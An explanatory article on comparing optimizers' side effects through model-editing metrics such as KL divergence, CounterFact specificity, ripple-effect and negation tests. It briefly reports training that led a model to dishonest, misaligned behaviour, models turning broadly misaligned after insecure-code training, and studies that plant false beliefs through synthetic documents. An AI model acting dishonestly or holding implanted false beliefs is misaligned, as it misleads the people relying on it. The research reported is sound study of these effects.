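# Using specificity and locality measures from model editing to compare the side effects of optimizers

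## Changing one behaviour of a model and measuring what else changes

Developers often alter a large language model, a program that produces text, after first building it. They may correct an outdated fact, remove private data or improve its arithmetic. The change in behaviour that the developer intends is the target change. An alteration usually also causes some off-target change, which is any other change in behaviour, good or bad. Researchers measure both against the base model, which is the model before the alteration. They can summarise the result as a side-effect ratio, the off-target change divided by the target change.

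Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the company had trained the preceding model, Opus 4.7, on business skills and on robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. In a simulated vending-machine business, the bad behaviour did not recur, but the new model fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals. It finished the simulated year with $2,992 at the highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. The two models also differ in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to the business training alone.

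*Behavioral Couplings* describes earlier work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found them misaligned on prompts unrelated to coding. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it, both open models, with the originals. Safety-related behaviour often shifted even when the training task was harmless, but on copyright the average shift was towards safer behaviour in both families.

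### Why training on one thing changes another

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

To write an answer, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The scores depend on the model's weights, often billions of adjustable numbers. The model uses largely the same weights to answer every prompt, whether it is about chemistry or the president of the United States.

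Most training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The developer chooses a loss, a number that is high when the model's output is bad, and calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Every weight then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ and θ′ are all the weights before and after the step, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the step size.

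*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives how one gradient step on one example changes the model's prediction on another. For a small learning rate η, the change in the log-probabilities on the second example is approximately −η · A · K · G. G is the gap between the model's prediction on the training example and the correct label, so a larger error produces a larger change. K measures how similar the two examples are, based on how much changing the same weights affects the model's scores on both. A adjusts for the model's current prediction on the second example. We should therefore expect off-target change wherever K is not close to zero.

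Ren demonstrated this with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the answer "4" on an image of a 9, which looks similar, and had almost no effect on an image of a 0. The pattern faded with continued training, plausibly because the training data also included 9s, so later steps corrected the error. A language model trained further on one narrow task gets no such correction on subjects outside that task.

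### Five ways of changing a model

Model editing changes a model's answer about a chosen fact. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) writes an edit as (s, r, o → o′), where a new object o′ replaces the old object o, and the subject s and relation r stay the same. In its example, the answer to "Who is the president of the USA?" changes from Trump to Biden. A question about the country's head of government should then get the new answer too, but the answer about the British prime minister should not change. The requirement that unrelated answers stay the same is called specificity, or locality. Some editors rewrite selected weights, and others store the new fact in an added memory. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) also describes editors that a developer trains in advance to convert an edit instruction into a weight update.

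In unlearning, by contrast, the developer trains a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Wang and colleagues define it narrowly, as removing the influence of individual training samples. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the data on which behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, the model ends up behaving as if it had never been trained on the forget set.

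In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. The loss is the average of −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to answer y given prompt x. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, point out that the answers come from a fixed outside source. SFT can therefore pull a model towards answers it would hardly ever produce itself.

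Reinforcement learning instead lets the model produce its own answers and rewards the good ones. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), step by step. The model samples a group of answers to one prompt, and a checker gives each a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Gradient steps then raise the probability of the tokens in above-average answers and lower it for the rest. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update. If all the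 answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO can also include a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model, usually the base model. In a study of side effects, this penalty reduces the movement that researchers want to measure. Shenfeld and colleagues trained without the penalty, as did Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*.

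Evolution strategies (ES) also learn from rewards, but they try out random changes to the weights and need no backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in a neural network. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of language models with billions of them. In each round their algorithm makes N copies of the model and adds different random noise εᵢ, scaled by a factor σ, to the weights of each copy. It scores every copy on the task and standardizes the rewards by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. It then averages the noise, weighted by the standardized rewards Zᵢ, and moves the original model by that average times a step size α:

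θ′ = θ + α · (1/N) · Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

If there were two copies and one scored 1 and the other 0, their standardized rewards would be +1 and −1, and the model would move towards the first copy's noise and away from the second's. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies, whereas earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

The average covers every weight, including those that don't affect the task. Those weights still move in a random direction each round, and over many rounds these movements can add up to drift, which is accumulated random change that the objective does not drive. Only measuring the model's behaviour can show whether this drift changes it much.

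### Measuring how far the answers have moved

The simplest measure of change is the share of questions a model answers correctly before and after. Researchers who want something finer compare the probabilities themselves, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible tokens, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is in nats because the formula uses the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

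Suppose that only two tokens are possible, that the base model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and that after training they stand at 0.5 and 0.5. With the base model as P and the trained model as Q, the divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.1532 ≈ 0.082 nats

The order of the two models matters. With the trained model as P, the same movement measures about 0.087 nats. That difference is small, but it grows when the base model is nearly certain. A move from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.5, 0.5) measures 0.64 nats with the base model as P and 1.61 with the trained model as P. Shenfeld and colleagues put the base model first, while Hoy and colleagues put the trained model first, so their figures are not directly comparable.

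*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) gives the standard definition of the divergence between two models over whole answers. It is the average, over answers sampled from one model, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to each answer. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each token, so a long answer can show more divergence than a short one even if the typical token's probability has changed by the same amount in both. Divergence per answer therefore means something different from divergence per token.

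KL divergence also doesn't measure whether a change is good. The shift in the example has a divergence of 0.082 nats whether the first token was the right answer or the wrong one. KL divergence doesn't track accuracy closely either. A shift from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) reverses the model's preferred answer, but its divergence is less than 0.001 nats. A shift from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.55, 0.45) has a larger divergence, 0.047 nats, and leaves the preferred answer unchanged.

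### The side-effect ratio and the choices behind it

With a measure of change in hand, the ratio itself is simple:

side-effect ratio = average change on the probe set / change on the target

The probe set is the fixed collection of inputs on which researchers measure off-target change. The ratio of the average change on these inputs to the change on the target is near 0 when the intervention changed little besides its target, and 1 when the two changes are equal.

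Hoy and colleagues published a version of this ratio. They trained a model successively on arithmetic puzzles, mathematics problems, chemistry questions and yes-or-no reading comprehension. After each stage they measured the KL divergence on test questions from the task just trained, and the mean divergence on the other three tasks. They summed each measure over the stages and divided the off-task total by the on-task total.

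Computing such a ratio requires deciding which inputs count as target and off-target, what distance to use and when to stop training, and readers can't see these decisions from the final number.

The target could be the exact training prompts, new questions of the same kind, or everything that ought to change along with them. For example, an edit that changes a model's answer about who is president should also change its answer about who is head of government. A researcher who includes the second question in the probe set for side effects will count this correct change as damage.

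The off-target inputs are harder to choose, because there is no complete list of what a model can do. Shenfeld and colleagues call the set of prior tasks vast or even unbounded, and they use six established benchmarks to represent it in their language-model experiments. The choice of inputs can determine the result. Suppose an intervention moves its target by 0.41 nats, moves one probe question by 0.082 nats and leaves three others unchanged. The average change over the four probes is 0.0205 nats, and the ratio of that average to the target's change is 0.05. Without the three unchanged questions, the ratio is 0.2.

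Measuring distance requires choosing which earlier model to compare with, as well as whether to use KL divergence or accuracy and which model comes first in the formula. In their ratio, Hoy and colleagues compared the model after each stage with the model immediately before it. If one stage shifts the chemistry answers and the next shifts them back, this method counts both shifts, whereas a comparison with the original model would show almost no change.

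The stopping point affects both the target change and the off-target change, and so the ratio between them. When Hoy and colleagues trained with ES on chemistry alone, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 68.1% after 100 rounds and to 76.5% after 300. But when they trained on four tasks in succession, 300 rounds per task caused a pronounced loss of performance on the earlier tasks, which 100 rounds largely avoided. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also found that divergence from the base model kept growing as ES training went on. If the target change levels off while the off-target change keeps growing, the ratio gets worse with every further step, even though the optimizer is the same.

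The same ratio can be defined for anything that changes a system in pursuit of a goal, including selective breeding, and this generality is much of its appeal. But if one optimizer scores 0.05 and another 0.2, the gap might reflect how they search, the model they started from, the task they trained on or the questions in the probe set. The ratio may therefore describe the optimizer together with the model, the task and the test, rather than the optimizer alone.

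## Specificity: testing facts that an edit should leave alone

A model edit is meant to change one fact, so every other fact can be used to test for side effects. Researchers have scored edits this way since at least 2021, and have repeatedly found that editors with good scores had done damage that the scores did not reflect. Anyone comparing optimizers by their side effects would face the same problem.

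### Scoring one edit on CounterFact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a still widely used dataset of 21,919 edits that each install a false statement. The base model usually assigns the false answer a low probability, so if that answer becomes more probable than the true one after the edit, the edit is probably the cause.

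In one record, the editor tries to change the model's completion of "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" from Ankara to Glasgow. The record also holds two paraphrases of this prompt, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in", and ten neighbourhood prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, including the Turkish news channel TRT Haber. Meng and colleagues found these neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for subjects with the same relation and true object. A model tends to represent such subjects similarly, so an edit to one is more likely to affect the others.

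The scores compare the probabilities of just two answers. Let oᶜ be the correct object (Ankara), o* the new object (Glasgow) and P′ a probability in the edited model:

- Efficacy score: the share of edited prompts for which P′(o*) > P′(oᶜ)
- Paraphrase score: the share of paraphrases for which P′(o*) > P′(oᶜ)
- Neighbourhood score: the share of neighbourhood prompts for which P′(oᶜ) > P′(o*)

Each score has a companion "magnitude", which is the average difference between the two probabilities.

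Suppose the edited model completes the Gazi University prompt with Glasgow at a probability of 0.60 and Ankara at 0.05. The edit counts as a success, with a magnitude of 0.55. For TRT Haber, suppose the base model gave Ankara 0.30 and Glasgow 0.02, and the edited model gives Ankara 0.12 and Glasgow 0.10. The edit has made the wrong city five times as likely, but the neighbour still passes because Ankara is ahead, so the neighbourhood score doesn't change. The magnitude does change, falling from 0.28 to 0.02.

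Meng and colleagues used these scores to test their own editor, ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a store of facts and calculates a small update that changes the entry for one subject while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, ROME had an efficacy score of 100%, a paraphrase score of 96.4% and a neighbourhood score of 75.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 100%, 87.9% and 40.4%.

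ROME's neighbourhood score of 75.4% is close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Even before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the wrong city, language or profession a higher probability than the right one for about a fifth of the neighbours. ROME therefore lowered the score by 2.7 points and fine-tuning lowered it by 37.7. These are net figures, so if an edit spoils some neighbours and corrects others, the two effects partly cancel.

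### Unrelated questions in zsRE

The other standard dataset is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a set of questions and answers that researchers adapted for editing. Its edits install true facts. For example, one record sets the year the army commissioned the Panzer 58 tank to 1958. To test specificity, the same record includes an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. Specificity is the edited model's accuracy on such questions, measured against the dataset's answers.

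Meng and colleagues found almost no difference between editors on this test. The unedited GPT-2 XL scored 24.2%, and the seven editors they tried scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Fine-tuning lowered the score by only one point, although it had almost halved the neighbourhood score on CounterFact. They concluded that the zsRE score is not a sensitive measure of damage, because its questions come from a vast space of possible facts and spillover is most likely near the edited subject.

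Mitchell, Lin and colleagues responded to the same difficulty by choosing harder questions in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022). They call inputs that an edit should affect "in-scope" and all others "out-of-scope". A hard out-of-scope question closely resembles the edit. For an edit about the classification of the ship USS Lawrence, for example, the hard question is about the classification of USS Sumner. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues found such questions automatically by searching the dataset for text that another model represents as similar to the edit.

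Wang and colleagues give the general definition of locality that underlies these tests. If f is the base model, f* the edited model and O a set of out-of-scope inputs, then

locality = average over x in O of 1{ f*(x) = f(x) }

The term in braces counts as 1 when both models give the same answer and 0 when they don't. In practice, O is a sample the researchers choose.

This definition does not mention correct answers, whereas the zsRE score depends on them. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) scored zsRE edits by the share of predictions that stayed the same. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, locality was 99.2% for ROME and 37.2% for fine-tuning. The gap is 62 points, compared with one point when Meng and colleagues scored accuracy. The two studies used different models and fine-tuning set-ups, so only part of this contrast is due to the scoring. But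 ROME's lower score in Meng and colleagues' paper, 24% compared with 99%, does not mean that it did more damage there.

### CounterFact+: mentioning the edit first

Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, showed that CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts were also too easy. They used ROME to make a small version of GPT-2 place the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt about Barack Obama's birthplace first mentioned the Louvre, the edited model answered "Rome". They call such associations "loud facts". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison of only the "Paris" and "Rome" scores cannot detect.

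Their revised benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement in front of every neighbourhood prompt. For example, one edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English, and one of its neighbourhood prompts is about the philosopher Montesquieu. The new prompt is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct continuation is still "French".

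They tested ROME, constrained fine-tuning (which limits how far any weight can move) and MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads its changes over several layers. The neighbourhood scores for GPT-J were:

| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also does worse on CounterFact+, possibly because language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so part of the fall is not a side effect of editing. Compared with the unedited model on the same prompts, ROME's drop in specificity grows from 0.04 on the original prompts to 0.30 on CounterFact+, MEMIT's from 0.01 to 0.23, and constrained fine-tuning's from 0.04 to 0.09. The most specific of the three is therefore MEMIT on the original prompts but constrained fine-tuning on CounterFact+. However,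 edits made by constrained fine-tuning carry over less well to paraphrases, where it scored 47.9% against ROME's 99.1% in tests on GPT-J by Meng and colleagues.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also introduced the KL divergence between the base and edited models' next-token probabilities, in that order, as a measure on the neighbourhood prompts. It uses every possible next token instead of two. Both models read the same prompt, so a shared tendency to repeat the preceding sentence does not count as a side effect. From CounterFact to CounterFact+, the divergence on GPT-J rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The values are tiny, between about 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. Their code may have averaged over the vocabulary instead of summing, so the ratios are safer to use than the values.

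All of these tests applied one edit at a time. The idea for the new prompts came from inspecting failures by hand, so the prompts may not detect other kinds of failure.

### Why a reference answer is a poor stand-in for the base model

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited specificity scores in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They distinguish three scores that use the dataset's reference answer. Exact-match accuracy requires the model to generate exactly that answer. Contrastive accuracy, which is essentially CounterFact's neighbourhood score, requires the reference answer to be more probable than the edit's new answer. Token accuracy, the usual choice for zsRE, is the share of the reference answer's tokens that the model ranks first at their positions.

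To calculate token accuracy, a program gives the model the question and the reference answer and checks the model's prediction at each position in the answer. This procedure, called teacher forcing, helps the model a lot, because once it has read "Massachusetts", it may well predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Teacher forcing can also inflate measurements of target change. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editor's measured success fell when models had to generate answers unaided, and fell further for weaker editors.

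Liu and colleagues tested how often reference answers match what a model said before editing. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions and had another language model, gpt-5-nano, judge whether each response agreed with the reference answer. Only about 33% did. For the other two thirds, accuracy against the reference answer doesn't measure whether an edit preserved the model's response, because the base model never gave that answer.

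Even when the base model's answer agreed in substance with the reference, it matched the reference string exactly only 0.5% of the time, because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Token accuracy was nearly as high on questions where the model disagreed with the reference (37.6%) as on those where it agreed (40.6%). Since token accuracy hardly depends on whether the model has the fact, it is a weak measure of whether an edit preserved it.

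The base model agreed with 51% of the reference answers in CounterFact, which is better but still low. Contrastive accuracy was 97.6% where the model agreed with the reference and still 81.2% where it gave some other answer.

A score based on a reference answer y has the form l(y, f*(x)), where l measures error, and does not include the base model f. Liu and colleagues argue that specificity should instead be d(f(x), f*(x)), a distance between the two models' behaviour on the same question.

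Accuracy and agreement with the base model can give different results, as an example from Meng and colleagues shows. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. After the model was edited to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, two of the editors made it say that Millikan worked in medicine too, while with ROME it still placed him in astronomy. If the reference answer is "physics", all of these responses are wrong, so accuracy doesn't distinguish an editor that changed the answer from one that left it alone, but a comparison with the base model does.

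An edit can also correct a fact it was not meant to change. If it changed the model's answer for Millikan's field from astronomy to physics, accuracy would go up, but the comparison with the base model would record a side effect. Off-target change includes improvements, so a side-effect ratio needs the comparison with the base model. Accuracy can then help show whether the change did harm.

*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, counting a fact as damaged only if the model answered correctly before the edit but not after it. This avoids blaming an edit for the base model's errors. It also leaves out any change from one wrong answer to another, such as when the model's answer for Millikan's field changes from astronomy to medicine.

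### Weakening the protection of other facts

Liu and colleagues then made the side effects worse on purpose and checked which scores responded. They used MEMIT, which chooses a weight change Δ by minimising

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

W is the existing weight matrix. In the first sum, kᵢ is the model's internal representation of a fact to be edited, and mᵢ is the output that would produce the new answer. In the second, kⱼ represents a fact to be preserved, and Δkⱼ is the change the edit causes in the layer's output for that fact. The number λ sets the penalty for such changes. Its usual value is 15,000, and Liu and colleagues varied it from 1.5 million down to 150. At each setting, they made 2,000 simultaneous edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

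They compared the reference-answer scores with two measures of distance from the base model. One was KL divergence, with the base model first, calculated for the token that follows the question. The other was top-k overlap. For this measure, they list the k tokens that each model considers most likely to come next and calculate the share of tokens common to both lists:

top-k overlap = |Sₖ(base) ∩ Sₖ(edited)| / k

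If four of the base model's five most likely tokens are still among the edited model's five most likely, the top-5 overlap is 80%. The tokens' order and probabilities within each list don't affect the overlap. With k = 1, the measure is the share of questions on which the most likely next token is unchanged, which amounts to Wang and colleagues' definition of locality applied to a single token.

The results for zsRE and for a version of CounterFact called Multi-CounterFact were as follows, with overlap and accuracy in per cent:

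| Penalty λ | CounterFact: KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap | Contrastive accuracy | zsRE: KL (nats) | Top-1 overlap | Token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 100 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 38.5 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 89.7 | 0.046 | 82.6 | 39.4 |
| 150,000 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 89.2 | 0.448 | 56.0 | 42.2 |
| 15,000 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 87.7 | 0.659 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| 1,500 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 0.761 | 38.4 | 43.1 |
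| 150 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 1.032 | 29.4 | 42.9 |

On CounterFact, the KL divergence grew about 37-fold as the penalty weakened, and the share of questions with an unchanged top token fell by 21 points, but contrastive accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. A researcher who measured only contrastive accuracy might report that weakening the penalty had almost no side effects.

On zsRE, at the weakest penalty, the edits changed the most likely next token on about 70% of the supposedly unaffected questions, yet token accuracy rose. Exact-match accuracy also rose, from 0.2% to as much as 5.2%. Plausibly, 2,000 edits with short answers taught the model to answer in zsRE's terse style, which would bring its responses closer to the reference strings whether or not it had preserved the facts.

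The contrast was less extreme on other models. In the same experiment on CounterFact, contrastive accuracy fell by 9 points for GPT-2 XL and by 17 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while top-1 overlap fell by about 38 points for both. Contrastive accuracy does respond to damage, then, but how much depends on the model. KL divergence was also an imperfect measure of damage. For Qwen on zsRE, it fell slightly, from 5.02 to 4.76 nats, at the weakest penalty setting, even though top-1 overlap kept falling.

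Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their measures, which use only the model's output at the last token of the question and so cover only the start of the answer. The top token can change even though the model still names the same city, as when "Ankara" becomes "The city of Ankara". It can also stay the same when the answer changes, since two answers that begin with "The" may name different cities. Comparing full answers would be more informative but would take more computation.

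The other limit is that Liu and colleagues judged each score by how closely it followed the strength of the penalty, which they note does not fully determine how well an edit preserves other behaviour. The penalty restricts changes inside the network, and KL divergence measures changes in its output, so we should expect the two to agree. Their agreement is good evidence that KL divergence detects change, but it doesn't establish that the change was harmful. Contrastive accuracy may have stayed high partly because most of the facts survived. In a more independent check, Liu and colleagues ranked ten editors, and the KL rankings agreed much better across the two datasets than the reference-answer rankings did.

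The older scores are still in use. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), which appeared a month after the audit, measures specificity on zsRE against the dataset's answers and on CounterFact by comparing two candidate answers.

### What an optimizer comparison can borrow

Mitchell and colleagues point out that testing whether an editor preserves the base model's predictions generally requires no reference answers. A comparison of optimizers that measures change from the base model can therefore include prompts with no single correct answer, such as requests for advice or a story. Requiring reference answers would limit the prompts to quiz questions, where a model trained by reinforcement learning might gain or lose points simply by changing the format of its answers.

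A comparison with the base model can miss side effects if it only records whether the answers match. *CounterMoral* (2026) describes edits to a model's moral judgements, such as whether neglecting one's duties shows irresponsibility or autonomy. The standard locality score checks whether the edited model's answers on ten similar scenarios match the base model's. This score was identical in every comparison and hid real differences between editing methods. A continuous scale would be even more important for optimizers if they cause small shifts on many prompts without changing the preferred answer on most of them.

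*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) scores both kinds of change on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability on the edited prompt, divided by the largest possible rise. The neighbourhood score is 1 minus the change in the same answer's probability on a neighbouring prompt, again as a fraction of the largest possible change. In the invented example of TRT Haber, the probability of "Glasgow" rose from 0.02 to 0.10 and could have risen to 1, so the neighbourhood score is 1 − 0.08/0.98, or about 0.92. CounterFact's own score would have recorded only a pass. The neighbourhood score still tracks only one answer, so it would not register a rise in the probability of "Edinburgh".

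KL divergence takes every possible answer into account, and Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, report it for both edited and unrelated prompts. They made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct with several editors and measured the divergence from the base model at the positions where the answer appears. LocFT-BF, a fine-tuning method, produced a divergence of 15.9 nats on edited prompts and 10.1 on unrelated ones. Their own method, KLOD, which stops raising the new answer's probability once it is high enough, produced 4.9 and 1.1. Dividing the divergence on unrelated prompts by the divergence on edited prompts gives side-effect ratios of 0.64 for LocFT-BF and 0.23 for KLOD.

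These ratios understate the difference between the methods. Both editors succeeded on about 99.7% of the edits, and LocFT-BF caused nine times as much off-target divergence as the other, yet its ratio is less than three times as high. This is because LocFT-BF also moved the edited answers much further than it needed to, which enlarges the denominator and lowers the ratio. The problem is even clearer with ROME, which its creators designed for single edits. After 3,000 edits, it had moved the answers to the edited prompts by 14.3 nats but produced the intended answer only 15% of the time.

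A continuous distance such as KL divergence works well for measuring off-target change, because any movement away from the base model counts. Movement on the target also has to be in the intended direction, which KL divergence doesn't measure, so a comparison of optimizers should report how often each one produced the intended change alongside the divergence it caused on the target.

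## Ripple effects: changes that ought to follow from the edit

Specificity tests count a changed answer as damage, which makes sense only if the question is unrelated to the edit. Suppose a developer edits a model to say that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami instead of Paris Saint-Germain. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) points out that the model's answers about his league and country of residence may then have to change too, while other facts about him should stay the same. The paper calls the full set of changes that an edit implies its ripple effect.

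### RippleEdits: six tests of one edit

Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark, RippleEdits, from Wikidata. It covers 2,000 recently added facts, 1,000 random facts and 1,000 facts about popular subjects, with about 19 to 27 test questions per edit. They illustrate its six criteria with a false edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

- Logical generalization: Carminowe's siblings should now include Prince, because being a sibling is symmetric.
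- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's profession.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should now include Carminowe, because Prince founded the company.
- Subject aliasing: the new sibling should also appear when the question uses the name Prince Roger Nelson.
- Preservation: Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling.
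- Relation specificity: Prince's mother should stay the same.

The preservation and relation specificity criteria test for damage, and the other four test whether related facts change as they should. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions that the base model had answered correctly, so missing knowledge cannot explain a failure.

Three editors that change weights, including ROME and MEMIT, averaged between 38% and 66% across the criteria, depending on the model and the type of fact. They nearly always carried the edit over to aliases. Logical generalization was much harder, especially for popular subjects, which have more related facts to update. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% on random facts and 5.5% on popular ones. Stating the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that", without changing the weights, gave the best results. On a LLaMA model with 7 billion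 weights, this beat ROME by 29 points on average.

Cohen and colleagues also read samples of 200 failures. In the sample for ROME on LLaMA, the model kept its old answer in only about a fifth of cases, avoided answering in 45%, and produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

### MQuAKE: questions that need several facts

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested longer chains of reasoning. For example, after an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the model has to say who is married to the British prime minister. To answer, it must combine the edited fact with one it already has, who Sunak is married to. Other questions require three or four facts, and some chains contain several edits.

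Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions in the main test. After MEMIT's edits, the model recalled 96% of the edited facts but gave the right new answer to only 7.0% of the multi-step questions. After ROME's edits, it gave the right new answer to 7.4%, which rose to 19.9% when it was prompted to reason step by step.

A model can get the final answer to a multi-hop question wrong because the edit did not spread or because it damaged one of the other facts in the chain. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) therefore scores the edited fact, the unedited fact and the combined question separately.

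### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later editors have improved on these scores but have not solved the problem. Huang and colleagues, whose definition of damage appeared in the section on specificity, tested five editors on GPT-J with RippleEdits. On average, the editors correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed but damaged 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

Huang and colleagues then built an editor that handles both kinds of effect together. On an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, it scored 58% to 73% on three measures of wanted spread, and 64% and 72% on two measures of preservation. These were the best results in their comparison, which gave every editor a set of related facts along with each edit. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to find such related facts, describes logical generalization as the hardest kind of ripple effect.

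Stating a fact in the prompt also has a weakness that the RippleEdits questions did not test. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that when a user pushed back over several turns, beliefs that came from the prompt gave way more easily than beliefs that came from fine-tuning a model on 10,000 synthetic documents that take the false fact for granted. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that a Llama model rated many such documents as machine-written but still updated its beliefs when trained on them.

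### Negation tests

An editor can also succeed on the edited prompt by teaching little more than an association between two words. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this by adding "not" to the edit, to the test prompt or to both. One of their examples is the CounterFact edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. They made 2,000 edits per dataset with nine editors. For MEMIT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Multi-CounterFact, the edited models produced the new answer (here "English") this often:

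| Statement used for the edit | Test prompt | New answer produced |
|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | "… is" | 98.2% |
| "… is English" | "… is not" | 69.4% |
| "… is not English" | "… is not" | 97.8% |
| "… is not English" | "… is" | 81.5% |

The other eight editors gave similar results. But on the Wiki-Counterfact dataset, they did much better when only the test prompt contained "not", producing the new answer 4% to 8% of the time. Models edited with the negated statement still gave that answer to 34% to 56% of the positive prompts.

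The main results include no figures for the unedited model. If that model gives Darrieux's language as French, it might well complete "is not" with "English", so some of the 69.4% in the second row may have nothing to do with the edit. The fourth row is harder to explain this way, because there the edit stated that her language was not English and the model then gave it as English.

Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After editing with MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 93.4% of the edited Multi-CounterFact prompts as intended but correctly classified only 37.3% of the corresponding statements. These edits would look almost complete under a ratio that measures target change only on the edited prompt. Researchers should therefore include true-or-false questions and negated prompts when they test the consequences of an edit.

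### Which facts cause side effects and which suffer them

In real text, it is hard to tell whether a change beyond the edited fact is damage or something that ought to follow from the edit. Takahashi, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Side Effects of Rank-One Knowledge Editing*, largely avoided this difficulty by using invented facts. They generated random networks of 200 entities and 50 relations and trained small GPT-2-style models on them until the models had learned roughly 99% of the facts. Because the links are random, changing one fact gives little reason to change another, so nearly every change beyond the edited fact and its paraphrases is damage.

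After an edit with ROME, these models retained facts with the same relation as the edited fact but a different subject at least 99% of the time. They retained other facts about the same subject only 17% to 57% of the time, depending on the network and the size of the model. If the edit had changed a person's employer, for example, the model would be much more likely to lose that person's birthplace than other people's employers.

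ROME's method helps explain this. It adds a matrix to one layer's weights that has the form σuvᵀ, where σ is a number and u and v are vectors. When the layer receives an input k, the update changes its output by

σ(v · k)u

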